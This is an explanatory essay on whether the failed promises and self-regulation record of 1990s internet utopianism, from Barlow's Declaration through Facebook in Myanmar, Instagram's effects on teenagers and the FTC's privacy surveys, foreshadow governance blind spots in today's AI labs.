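# Does Past Internet Utopianism Predict Blind Spots in AI Lab Culture and Governance?

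## What did the early internet's promoters promise?

Internet utopianism is the belief, strongest in the 1990s, that computer networks would by their nature bring freedom, equality and prosperity. Its promoters included writers, activists, investors and eventually governments. Many of them also believed in self-regulation, meaning that the industry would write and enforce its own rules without legal compulsion. Much of what they promised never happened, and critics now say the pattern is being repeated by AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) argues that understanding today's libertarian thinking about AI has to begin with the Silicon Valley of the 1990s. Whether this history helps predict AI labs' blind spots depends first on what the promoters actually said.

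### Barlow's Declaration

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included the Communications Decency Act, a law that made it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He responded to the decency law from Davos, Switzerland, with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), a text of under a thousand words that he e-mailed to friends, asking them to pass it on.

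Barlow told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online. He argued that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, and nobody online had consented. He also argued that cyberspace lay outside every country's borders, that legal ideas of property, expression and identity did not apply there because they rested on physical matter, and that states could not use force on people who had no bodies there. He conceded that governments would continue to rule people's bodies offline.

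Barlow also promised that anyone could enter cyberspace, whatever their race, wealth, military power or birth, and say anything without fear of being forced into silence. Its members would deal with their own wrongs: "we will identify them and address them by our means." Rules would emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the common good, and the Golden Rule would be the one law that everybody recognised. Harmful speech would have to stay because Barlow thought that nobody could separate it from the rest.

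Barlow mixed moral argument with forecast. His claim that governments had no right to rule the network was about legitimacy. His claims that they had no means of ruling it, and that people would leave their prejudices behind when they logged on, were predictions that events could prove wrong. Describing the network as "an act of nature", and so as something that no one in particular built or owned, helped him combine the two. He warned against governments and the old media industries but said nothing about power that might develop inside the network, among the companies that ran it.

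It would be unfair to read Barlow's text as a policy paper, since he joked about its grandiosity in his covering e-mail and claimed no authority for it. But his views were not marginal. Four years later, the legal scholar James Boyle (2000), in *Foucault in Cyberspace*, still described libertarian argument as the default politics of the internet.

### From the communes to *Wired*

Many Americans of the 1960s would have found these hopes bizarre. In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley punched the word "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them round their necks, because they felt that the country's leaders were treating them as data. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Fred Turner asked how computers went from symbolising bureaucracy and the Vietnam War to symbolising personal liberation. Part of his answer is that computers became smaller and cheaper.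 That cannot be the whole explanation, because a desktop computer does not inherently flatten an organisation or free anyone, and an office network can bind workers more tightly to the firm. People had to give computers their utopian meaning, and Turner traced who those people were.

Turner divides the counterculture into two wings. The New Left marched and organised, while the group he calls the New Communalists gave up on politics and looked to technology and changes of consciousness instead. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes. Stewart Brand, a Stanford graduate who was comfortable among both artists and engineers, started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. It listed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside Hewlett-Packard calculators and the writings of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication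 in machines and living things.

Turner said in the 2017 interview *Don't Be Evil* that virtually all the communes had gone by 1973. Their former members still lived around San Francisco and needed work, and the computer industry was hiring. Brand and his friends began to think of the computer as the tool that might do what the communes and LSD had not. In 1985 Brand launched the Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link, or WELL, an early online discussion system. In 1993 Barlow and other members of Brand's circle helped create the magazine *Wired*, whose executive editor, Kevin Kelly, had edited one of the *Catalog*'s successors. In a 1995 *Time* article headlined "We Owe It All to the Hippies", Brand wrote that the real legacy of the sixties was the computer revolution.

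*Wired* also put Newt Gingrich, the conservative Republican who led the House of Representatives, on its cover. Turner argues that the communalists had admired technology and entrepreneurship from the start, and that their dislike of formal politics suited politicians who wanted to deregulate. He does not accept the usual explanation, that business captured and spoiled a radical movement.

Barlow expected governance to emerge of its own accord. In the communes, by Turner's account, it often emerged as rule by a few charismatic men. Turner said in the interview that when a group abolishes rules and offices, it loses the means to negotiate openly over who gets what, and charisma fills the gap. He called many communes of the period among the most authoritarian and racially segregated places he had ever examined. This is one historian's judgement from an interview, not a count, but the communes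 were the nearest thing the movement had to a trial of self-government.

Not everyone at *Wired* shared the most utopian view of the internet. *The Theory of the Virtual Class* quotes the magazine's managing editor, John Battelle, as saying that the early utopians had imagined an anarchic medium without rules. "That's a great thought, but it's not going to work," he said. He said the net would need sponsors and advertising, and would have to play by the rules of the market.

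### What critics said at the time

Two months before Barlow's Declaration, the English media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995) gave this mixture a name in *The Californian Ideology*. They described a faith that combined the free spirit of the hippies with the business ambition of the yuppies. Technological determinism, the idea that a technology brings about a particular kind of society whatever people decide, held the two together. Followers on the left expected an "electronic agora", a public square where everyone could speak without censorship, while those on the right expected an "electronic marketplace" where everyone could be an entrepreneur. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology was popular because its believers never had to choose between these futures.

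Barbrook and Cameron traced the appeal of the Californian Ideology to the working lives of the people who held it. Programmers, designers and engineers were well paid and had a great deal of freedom, but they worked on short contracts with no security. A creed that praised both personal freedom and the market made sense of that position. It also allowed what the two writers called "a wilful blindness" to the poverty, racism and pollution around these workers in California.

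The essay argued from history that federal money, through the military and the universities, had paid for almost all of the internet's first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Hobbyists who shared their work for free invented the personal computer. Some of the evidence is weaker, such as the essay's opening example, a British government grant for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a calculating machine he never finished. But the central point about public money is sound, and it undercuts any claim that the network grew by itself.

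Barbrook and Cameron held that France's Minitel refuted the belief that the state could only get in the way, though they admitted that its technology was out of date by 1995. The state telephone monopoly launched Minitel in 1981 as a system of small terminals that carried text services over telephone lines, and gave a free terminal to anyone who would do without a paper directory. The free terminals quickly brought in enough users to attract businesses and community groups. Millions of people booked tickets, chatted and organised politically on Minitel when hardly anyone elsewhere was online outside universities and hobbyist circles.

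It refutes that belief, but it doesn't show that states are good at building networks. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, wrote in *From Information to Communication* that telecommunications ministries and companies in many countries had prepared similar systems by the end of the 1970s. Nearly all disappointed, and France's was the exception. Feenberg suspected that too little coordination was partly to blame in the United States, since the Federal Communications Commission never set a standard for terminals.

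*Wired*'s publisher, Louis Rossetto, replied that *The Californian Ideology* showed "a profound ignorance of economics". The journalist Gary Kamiya accepted the essay's main points but rejected its suggestion that high-tech libertarianism revived racism. Both responses appear in the encyclopedia article of the same name.

In his 1997 essay "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community", the American political theorist Langdon Winner criticized cyberlibertarianism, the view that digital technology makes people free and that government regulation of it is harmful or futile. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010) reproduces long passages of the essay. Winner's main target was the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", a 1994 manifesto from a think tank close to Gingrich, which claimed that the people, not the government, own cyberspace. Winner found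 that "the people" meant private owners, who were very large communications companies, so an argument for individual liberty had become one for corporate liberty. The manifesto even opposed rules that would make cable and telephone firms compete with each other.

Winner's criticism in the 1990s came close to identifying in advance what Barlow had left out. He asked who would gain, who would lose and who would decide, and complained that cyberlibertarians took little interest in these questions. He pointed to the media mergers of the day, such as Disney's with ABC, and asked what had happened to the predicted collapse of large, centralised organisations. He advised examining even trivial-looking uses of a new technology early, because habits become institutions.

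### How the belief became policy

The law that Barlow denounced contained a clause he did not mention, Section 230, which helped the industry more than any manifesto did. Written by Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, it bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts on it. Someone libelled in a post can therefore sue the person who wrote it but generally not the website, whereas a newspaper can be sued for a libellous letter that it prints.

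Cox and Wyden were reacting to a New York court's 1995 decision against Prodigy, an early online service. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher, liable for a user's post, because the company moderated its message boards. A company that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty and protected services that removed offensive material in good faith. It left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force. Congress also stated a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had angered Barlow, but Section 230 survived.

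A few days later, on 1 July, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. According to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), eighteen federal agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a presidential adviser, with contributions from many businesses and trade associations. Magaziner called the document a commitment by government not to act. In the summary reprinted in *Electronic Commerce Initiative*, the first principle is "The private sector should lead," and the second is that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.

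The White House gave three reasons for limiting regulation of the internet. Technology was changing so fast that rules would be out of date before they took effect. Frameworks built for telephones, radio and television might not fit a decentralised network. Private companies had driven the internet's expansion, although the White House acknowledged that government had helped to finance its beginnings. It said that where officials had to step in, they should aim for a legal environment that was "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". The administration preferred to deal with offensive content through filters and rating systems rather than law. It also backed self-regulation on privacy, but promised to reconsider if that failed.

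Clinton directed federal departments to follow these principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). Within days, the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, welcomed them and likened them to its own (W3C, 1997). In 1998, the United States and Japan repeated the rule that the private sector should lead in a joint statement (White House, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1998).

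The Framework kept only the part of the Declaration's vision in which industry governed itself. Barlow had wanted to be rid of property law online and had mocked industries that claimed to own speech, but the administration asked for stronger international protection of copyright, patents and trademarks, as well as enforceable contracts and action against fraud. Businesses had helped to shape the Framework, so it is hard to tell how far officials were persuaded by the idea of self-governance and how far they were accommodating business interests.

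### How it became a company mission

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, filed papers to sell shares to the public on 29 April 2004 (the date is from the newspaper text of their *An owners manual for Google's shareholders*). Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* opens with the statement that Google is not a conventional company. Under the heading "Don't be evil", the founders wrote that shareholders would do better in the long run from a company that did good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains". They believed that a company "trustworthy and interested in the public good" should organise the world's information, and concluded, "Google therefore has a responsibility to the world." They gave this as a reason for share classes that kept voting power with insiders. They mentioned that some people had privacy concerns about Gmail's targeted advertising, but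 said they believed Gmail protected its users' privacy. A year later, in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*, they called "Don't be evil" the company's "moral compass".

Mark Zuckerberg's letter came with Facebook's IPO filing, which *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* dates to 1 February 2012. In *Facebook IPO*, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that Facebook was not originally meant to be a company and that it existed "to make the world more open and connected". He told investors how the mission and the business fitted together: "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services."

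In the letter, Zuckerberg also predicted that more sharing would give people a better understanding of how others live, make governments more responsive and officials more accountable, and lead to the emergence of "pro-internet" leaders in every country. Sixteen years after Barlow told governments to stay away, Zuckerberg expected the network to improve them. He hoped the world's information would come to flow through a network "built from the bottom up", though one company controlled the service he was describing, which had more than 800 million users. Winner's 1997 complaint fits this passage well.

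Zuckerberg also described a working method, the Hacker Way, which meant releasing early, learning from small changes, and testing thousands of versions of the site at once. One saying was "Move fast and break things", and he explained that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. He was writing about software, where an engineer can usually undo a mistake. The letter gives no separate rule for mistakes that affect people outside the company.

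Turner, who spent time inside both companies, thought that the wish to do good was real. At Google he saw it lead to the circular reasoning that information is good for people, Google provides information, and so whatever is good for Google is good for people. He also thought that the utopian talk was politically useful, because a company that Washington sees as the home of the future can argue that nobody should regulate the future. A founder can believe in a mission and also profit from saying so, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether belief or money caused a particular failure.

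### What "predict" has to mean

Some AI labs' missions also sound like these letters, but that alone predicts nothing, because new technologies have nearly always had visionary promoters. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, noted that people had hailed the factory, the telephone, radio, television and nuclear power as liberating forces, and Slate's *Is Cybertopianism Really Such a Bad Thing?* quotes his view that any powerful new technology "always brings with it a wave of visionary enthusiasm". If every industry begins this way, whatever its later record, we cannot use that enthusiasm to predict which ones will go wrong or how.

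A blind spot is a foreseeable harm or governance weakness that an organisation's beliefs, measures or incentives keep it from seeing or acting on. Predicting one requires a pattern drawn from the internet record and stated before anyone looks at AI companies. Otherwise a critic can search a long list of platform failures for one that matches a current AI scandal. The pattern also has to be specific enough that some companies might not fit it. For example, "firms that judge themselves by how much people use a product are slow to notice harm to those same people" could turn out false, whereas "technology firms overpromise" fits every firm.

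The pattern then has to show up in what AI companies do, when every company is judged by the same standard and those that do not fit are counted too.

To be evidence of shared utopianism, a resemblance between AI labs and the early internet's promoters has to go beyond what any profitable industry would show. Chemical makers and banks also resist regulation, offer to police themselves and play down harm, and utopianism isn't needed to explain it. If AI labs do only the same, their revenue explains it and the history of the internet adds little. But there is some reason to think that belief matters too. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, the media scholar Thomas Streeter argued that economic interest alone could not explain why so many people in the computer world found faith in markets so compelling, even thrilling. Cases where the two conflict could separate belief from interest, as when a company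 ignores a harm that would have been cheap to fix, or gives up money for its mission and still misses the problem.

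## Which promises failed, and what did the platform companies miss?

The promoters' promises have fared very differently. Internet access spread roughly as they expected, while their predictions about politics and schooling did much worse.

### Access and free services

The internet's promoters were largely right about access, except in the poorest countries. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people now use the internet, 76 per cent of the world's population. Barlow promised a space that anyone could enter whatever their wealth, but 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online and only 32 per cent in low-income ones. Lack of a signal explains little of this gap, because 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Price is one obstacle, since a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries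 costs a median of 6.1 per cent of average income, three times the usual affordability target.

They were also right that much would be free. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated the value of ten popular digital services using choice experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries. Participants in such experiments choose between keeping a service and taking money to give it up, and researchers carry out some of the choices so that people have a reason to answer honestly. The estimated total was more than $2.5 trillion. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* gives $284 billion for Facebook alone, more than twice what its owner, Meta, earned worldwide from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The gains were larger, relative to income, for poorer people and poorer countries.

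These figures need some care because four of the study's eight authors worked at Meta, and *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations* (Tufts, 2023) describes the participants as Facebook users. The amount a person would need to be paid to leave a network also depends on everyone else staying. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested this with American college students. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram left the students better off. The value turned negative once the researchers counted what people lose by being off an app that their peers use, and many active users would have preferred that the apps didn't exist. Users do gain from free services, but the estimates in the trillions probably overstate how much they gain from social media.

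### Democracy and free expression

Zuckerberg predicted in 2012 that more sharing would help people understand one another and make governments more accountable. The broadest test of such claims is *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022). They gathered 496 articles and coded 354 associations between digital media use and the ten most-studied political outcomes, marking each association as good or bad for democracy.

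People who use digital media more tend to take part in politics more, and most studies find that they know more about politics and see a wider range of news. They also tend to trust institutions less and to be more polarised. Most studies linked digital media with populism, hate and exposure to misinformation. The findings on hate are evidence against Barlow's expectation that people would leave their prejudices behind when they went online.

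Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and people who go online a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 24 articles whose methods allowed causal conclusions. They found much the same split, though individual results were less consistent. One field experiment exposed Twitter users to opposing views and made them more polarised, while another gave Facebook users news from the other side and made them less hostile to it. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only where nationalist feeling was already strong.

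Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the damage in Europe and the United States, though few researchers had studied authoritarian countries. Whether a loss of trust is harmful also depends on the government. In Malaysia, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government, which a democrat might welcome.

There is some reason to discount the favourable findings, because they were more common among researchers who did not share their data. On outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, those researchers reported 103 favourable results and 33 unfavourable ones, while those who shared their data reported 19 and 14. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that another team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and reached the same conclusions. Oswald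 says there that researchers still urgently need to establish "What causes what?" On this evidence, the promise about democracy half failed, because the internet brought more people into politics without making them trust or understand each other more.

Barlow's claim that governments had no means of ruling the network was wrong. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores countries each year on how free their people are online. Its publication *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that global internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year running. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in 8. Iranians used social media to help organise protests in January 2026, and their government responded with a near-total 20-day shutdown. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the Iranian government cut off most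 of the population for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. It later allowed "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price, for customers who agreed to surveillance.

Funding cuts forced Freedom House to drop 34 countries from this edition. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports its finding that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in "free" countries, a share that depends on which countries it still covers. The shutdowns happened regardless of how countries are scored. Internet freedom also improved in Bangladesh and the Gambia, but after people in each country had removed a repressive leader.

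### Laptops for schoolchildren

Nicholas Negroponte, the MIT professor who was the first investor in *Wired*, launched One Laptop per Child in 2005 to give cheap, sturdy computers to children in poor countries. More than 40 countries took it up. In Peru, researchers randomly assigned 296 rural primary schools to receive the laptops from 2009 and 235 to a comparison group, and followed the schools for ten years.

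*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) found that laptops had no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. The children became better at using computers, but their general cognitive skills did not improve. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) rules out average gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading, both very small. Pupils in the laptop schools were slightly less likely to move up a grade each year, though that result is only borderline significant.

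The most likely explanation is that teachers hardly used the laptops in class. Training did not improve the teachers' digital skills, and only about a fifth of the pupils took their laptops home. The comparison schools also received some laptops from 2011, which would shrink any measured effect, but a large gap in access remained. The trial tested computers, not internet connections, and VoxDev cites another Peruvian study in which the benefits of school internet access grew over several years. Still, the hope that children would teach themselves if given laptops failed the best test anyone has run.

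### What the companies measured

A promise can fail without the company that made it having a blind spot. For example, Iran's government, not a platform, cut off Iranians' access. To find a company's blind spots, we have to look at what its staff knew and what they were trying to increase.

For Facebook this was engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks or return visits. Its software estimates how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed, so the people who set the weights decide which reactions count most.

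In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* (2021) used internal documents to describe what followed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. The new ranking gave a like one point and a substantial comment thirty. People comment at length when they are angry, and Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to keep their audience. Staff proposed a correction, which the company applied to political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if doing so would significantly reduce interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source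 of the world's divisions.

The good intention had turned into a number, and staff who wanted to correct the number had to show that they wouldn't lower it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had a mobile phone before 2013. Then the government let in foreign operators, the price of a SIM card fell sharply, and by 2018 about 18 million people were using Facebook, most of whom used little else online. Many posts attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in a mainly Buddhist country.

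In *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar*, Steve Stecklow of Reuters (2018) found that outside researchers and activists had been warning Facebook staff about the problem since 2013. One of them, the entrepreneur David Madden, gave a talk at the company's headquarters in 2015 and compared Facebook's possible role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. In early 2015, only two Burmese speakers were reviewing posts. Even in 2018, Facebook's automatic translation turned a call to kill every Muslim in sight into a remark about a rainbow.

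In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The following April, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped inflammatory messages spreading through its Messenger app. He apologised after Myanmar civil society groups wrote to him that they had found and reported those messages themselves, and that Facebook had taken days to respond.

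Later in 2018, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called for the prosecution of senior generals for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response as "slow and ineffective", though improving. The mission did not find that Facebook had caused the violence. It asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to attacks, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech for Myanmar. Amnesty International (2022), in *The Social Atrocity*, went further and argued that ranking by engagement had actively spread anti-Rohingya posts.

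Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to review its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants concluded in November 2018 that people were using the platform to incite violence offline, and that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes the country needed. Facebook agreed that it had not been doing enough. By then it had about a hundred Burmese speakers reviewing posts and had banned the army's commander-in-chief.

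Some Facebook staff had heard specific warnings years before the killings. The company was tracking growth and engagement, and both looked excellent. Neither measure could have revealed the danger, because people could be at risk without using Facebook.

Hiring a few dozen Burmese speakers in 2015 would have cost Facebook almost nothing relative to its $3.7 billion profit that year, so greed is a poor explanation for the delay. There is some evidence that belief in connecting people played a part. In a 2016 memo that BuzzFeed News later published, the Facebook vice-president Andrew Bosworth wrote that connecting more people was "*de facto* good", even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook's tools. Bosworth later said that he had never agreed with the memo and had written it to provoke debate, and Zuckerberg said that he strongly disagreed with it. Neglect of a small,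 poor market could also explain the delay, and public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

### Teenagers on Instagram

Meta had done its own research on Instagram, which it also owns. Georgia Wells, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal* (2021) published the findings in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. Staff had written on one slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents and given them to the newspaper.

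The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It said that for 11 of the 12 difficulties the researchers asked about, more of the girls who had the difficulty thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. Some of the studies involved only about 40 teenagers. These are fair points, and teenagers' own accounts of what made them feel bad cannot prove cause. But body image was the one exception among the 12, and the public learned of the result from a leak.

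In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had returned as a consultant, wrote to warn Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey in which about one in eight users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week. Meta's published safety figures counted how often people saw posts that broke its rules. A message can upset a child without breaking any rule, so Béjar wanted the company to track what users said had happened to them. In 2026 he testified that Meta had focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this harmed their well-being (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

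In 2023, 29 states brought a case against Meta that reached a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. They alleged that the company had deliberately designed addictive features, hidden what it knew and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Their lawyers produced an internal memo showing that Meta knew its opt-in safety tools were not effective. One of these tools was Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling that Instagram launched in 2021 but did not make a default for teenagers until September 2024. Benton and Hajdari, in *Meta agrees to pay $17bn in landmark US child-safety settlement deal*, quote Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as replying that "most teens didn't want it" and that the company had gone ahead anyway. He also said that some measures worked and others did not, and that there were "no silver bullets".

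The jury never decided those allegations, because Meta settled on 26 August while denying wrongdoing. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Another $5 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar protections and paying a matching sum. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with the 29 states the same day, after questioning the lawyers about its details at a hearing (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Totals differ between reports because other states settled as well.

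*Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta will also hide like counts. These protections are on by default, unlike the opt-in tools in the memo. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. If TikTok and YouTube join, the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta argues that restricting one app sends teenagers to another. This is a real problem for any company that acts alone, but it also gives the company a convenient reason not to act.

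In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that using them compulsively since childhood had led to depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta. Meta said it would appeal and that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken consumer protection law by concealing what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms.

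A jury can decide whether a company was careless towards one person, but not whether social media has damaged a generation, which several researchers doubt. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers has argued that troubled teenagers may use social media more, which would produce the same correlation even if social media did no harm. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population.

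On the other side, *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) studied Facebook's first years, when it reached American colleges one after another, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. These students were older than the teenagers in the court cases, and the Facebook of 2004 had no personalised feed, so the result does not transfer directly to Instagram.

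Instagram could have a small average effect and still seriously harm a minority of users, which is what Kaley's lawyers argued and what Béjar's survey was designed to detect. The sceptics' evidence weakens the claim that Instagram caused an epidemic, but it doesn't affect the complaint about Take a Break, which rests on the conclusions of Meta's own staff about a tool the company was offering teenagers as protection.

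## Why did the internet industry fail to regulate itself?

Meta chose its own safety tools for teenagers and its own measures of whether they worked. The Clinton administration favored this kind of self-regulation for internet companies in its 1997 Framework. The clearest record of how it went is on privacy, because a government agency reviewed the industry's progress three times in three years, with figures each time.

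### Three surveys

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, judged websites by four "fair information" principles that American, Canadian and European officials had developed since the 1970s. Notice means a company tells people what data it collects and how it will use the data. Choice means people can refuse further uses, such as marketing or a sale to another firm. Access means people can see and correct the data a company holds about them, and security means the company takes reasonable steps to protect it. The Commission added that these principles would not work without enforcement, meaning a reliable way to penalise companies that broke the rules.

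In March 1998, the Federal Trade Commission searched more than 1,400 websites for any statement about personal information. In a sample of 674 sites representing American commercial sites in general, 92 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Fewer than 10 per cent of the children's sites gave parents any control. Four months after the Commission reported, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. But the Commission gave the industry more time to regulate its own handling of adults' data.

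The industry paid for the 1999 survey, which Mary Culnan of Georgetown University carried out. The Commission's report for that year, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), described real progress on notice. But only 10 per cent of the sites in Culnan's main sample, and 22 per cent of the 100 busiest sites, touched on all four principles. A majority of commissioners again decided it was too early for a law.

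Commission staff ran the next survey themselves in early 2000. They read the privacy statements on a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and, separately, on 91 of the 100 busiest sites. The Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that, among sites that collected identifying information, 20 per cent of the random sample and 42 per cent of the busiest group followed all four principles, at least in part.

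| Survey | Sites | Any privacy statement | All four principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, general sample | 674 | 14% | not reported |
| 1999, busy sites | 361 | 66% | 10% |
| 2000, busy sites | 335 | 88% | 20% |
| 1998, most popular | 111 | 71% | not reported |
| 1999, most popular | 100 | 93% | 22% |
| 2000, most popular | 91 | 100% | 42% |

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent exaggerates the progress, because the 1998 sample wasn't limited to busy sites. The standard for having a privacy statement was also low, since staff counted a single line such as "This is a Secure Order Form". By 2000 almost every busy site published something about privacy, which took little effort, but only half of the random sample let people refuse both marketing and the transfer of their details to other companies.

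In May 2000 the Commission voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring consumer websites to follow the four principles. An agency would write the detailed rules, and industry programmes would continue alongside them.

### Swindle's dissent

Commissioner Orson Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed". His best point was that the staff had compared their results with Culnan's from 1999 after applying a stricter test than hers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* uses the closest match to her method and puts adoption in 2000 at 25 per cent for the random sample and 57 per cent for the busiest sites. Adoption had more than doubled in a year, and Swindle saw no reason to give up on self-regulation yet. He also pointed out that no voluntary scheme gets a whole industry to match its leaders, so the majority had set a standard that nobody could meet.

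Swindle also complained that the majority had not weighed what a law would cost. Newspapers were already reporting that small websites had stopped serving children because of the new children's law, and one lawyer expected her clients to spend $60,000 to $100,000 a year complying with it. He argued that the Commission could already act against companies that broke their published promises, and that customers who disliked a site's policy could shop elsewhere.

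He was right that the survey measured what sites disclosed and not what they did, but this does little to support his argument. Some sites may have protected data without saying so, while others may have promised protection they didn't provide, and visitors couldn't tell them apart. Companies that promised nothing also had less to fear, because the Commission could pursue a company for breaking its privacy policy but generally couldn't require it to have one.

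Ira Rubinstein describes the wider dispute behind this one in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*. The economists Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard argued in 2001 that a good reputation was an online seller's main asset, so the market would punish any firm that misused its customers' data. The legal scholar Jerry Kang thought people were "largely clueless" about how companies processed their information. Kang's view is more convincing, because customers can't punish misuse they don't know about. Misuse by advertising networks was especially hard to notice, since they followed people from site to site without dealing with them directly. But Rubinstein is right that Kang and those who agreed with him never estimated what strict consent rules would cost, or how they would affect free services funded by advertising.

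### What Congress did

More than 30 bills in the Congress of 1999–2000 dealt with internet privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the only ones to pass were amendments about the government's own websites.

A new chairman, Timothy Muris, then changed the Commission's position. In October 2001 he said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable law, and promised 50 per cent more resources for enforcing existing laws (Federal Trade Commission (2001)). His main evidence was a recent financial privacy law that made banks send customers notices. "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," he said, in a speech covered by Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001). This was a reasonable objection to a law built on notices, but it applied equally to the industry's own programmes,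 which also relied on them.

Muris also proposed a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls, which Rubinstein describes as wildly successful. Consumers only had to make one simple decision, and the government made companies respect it.

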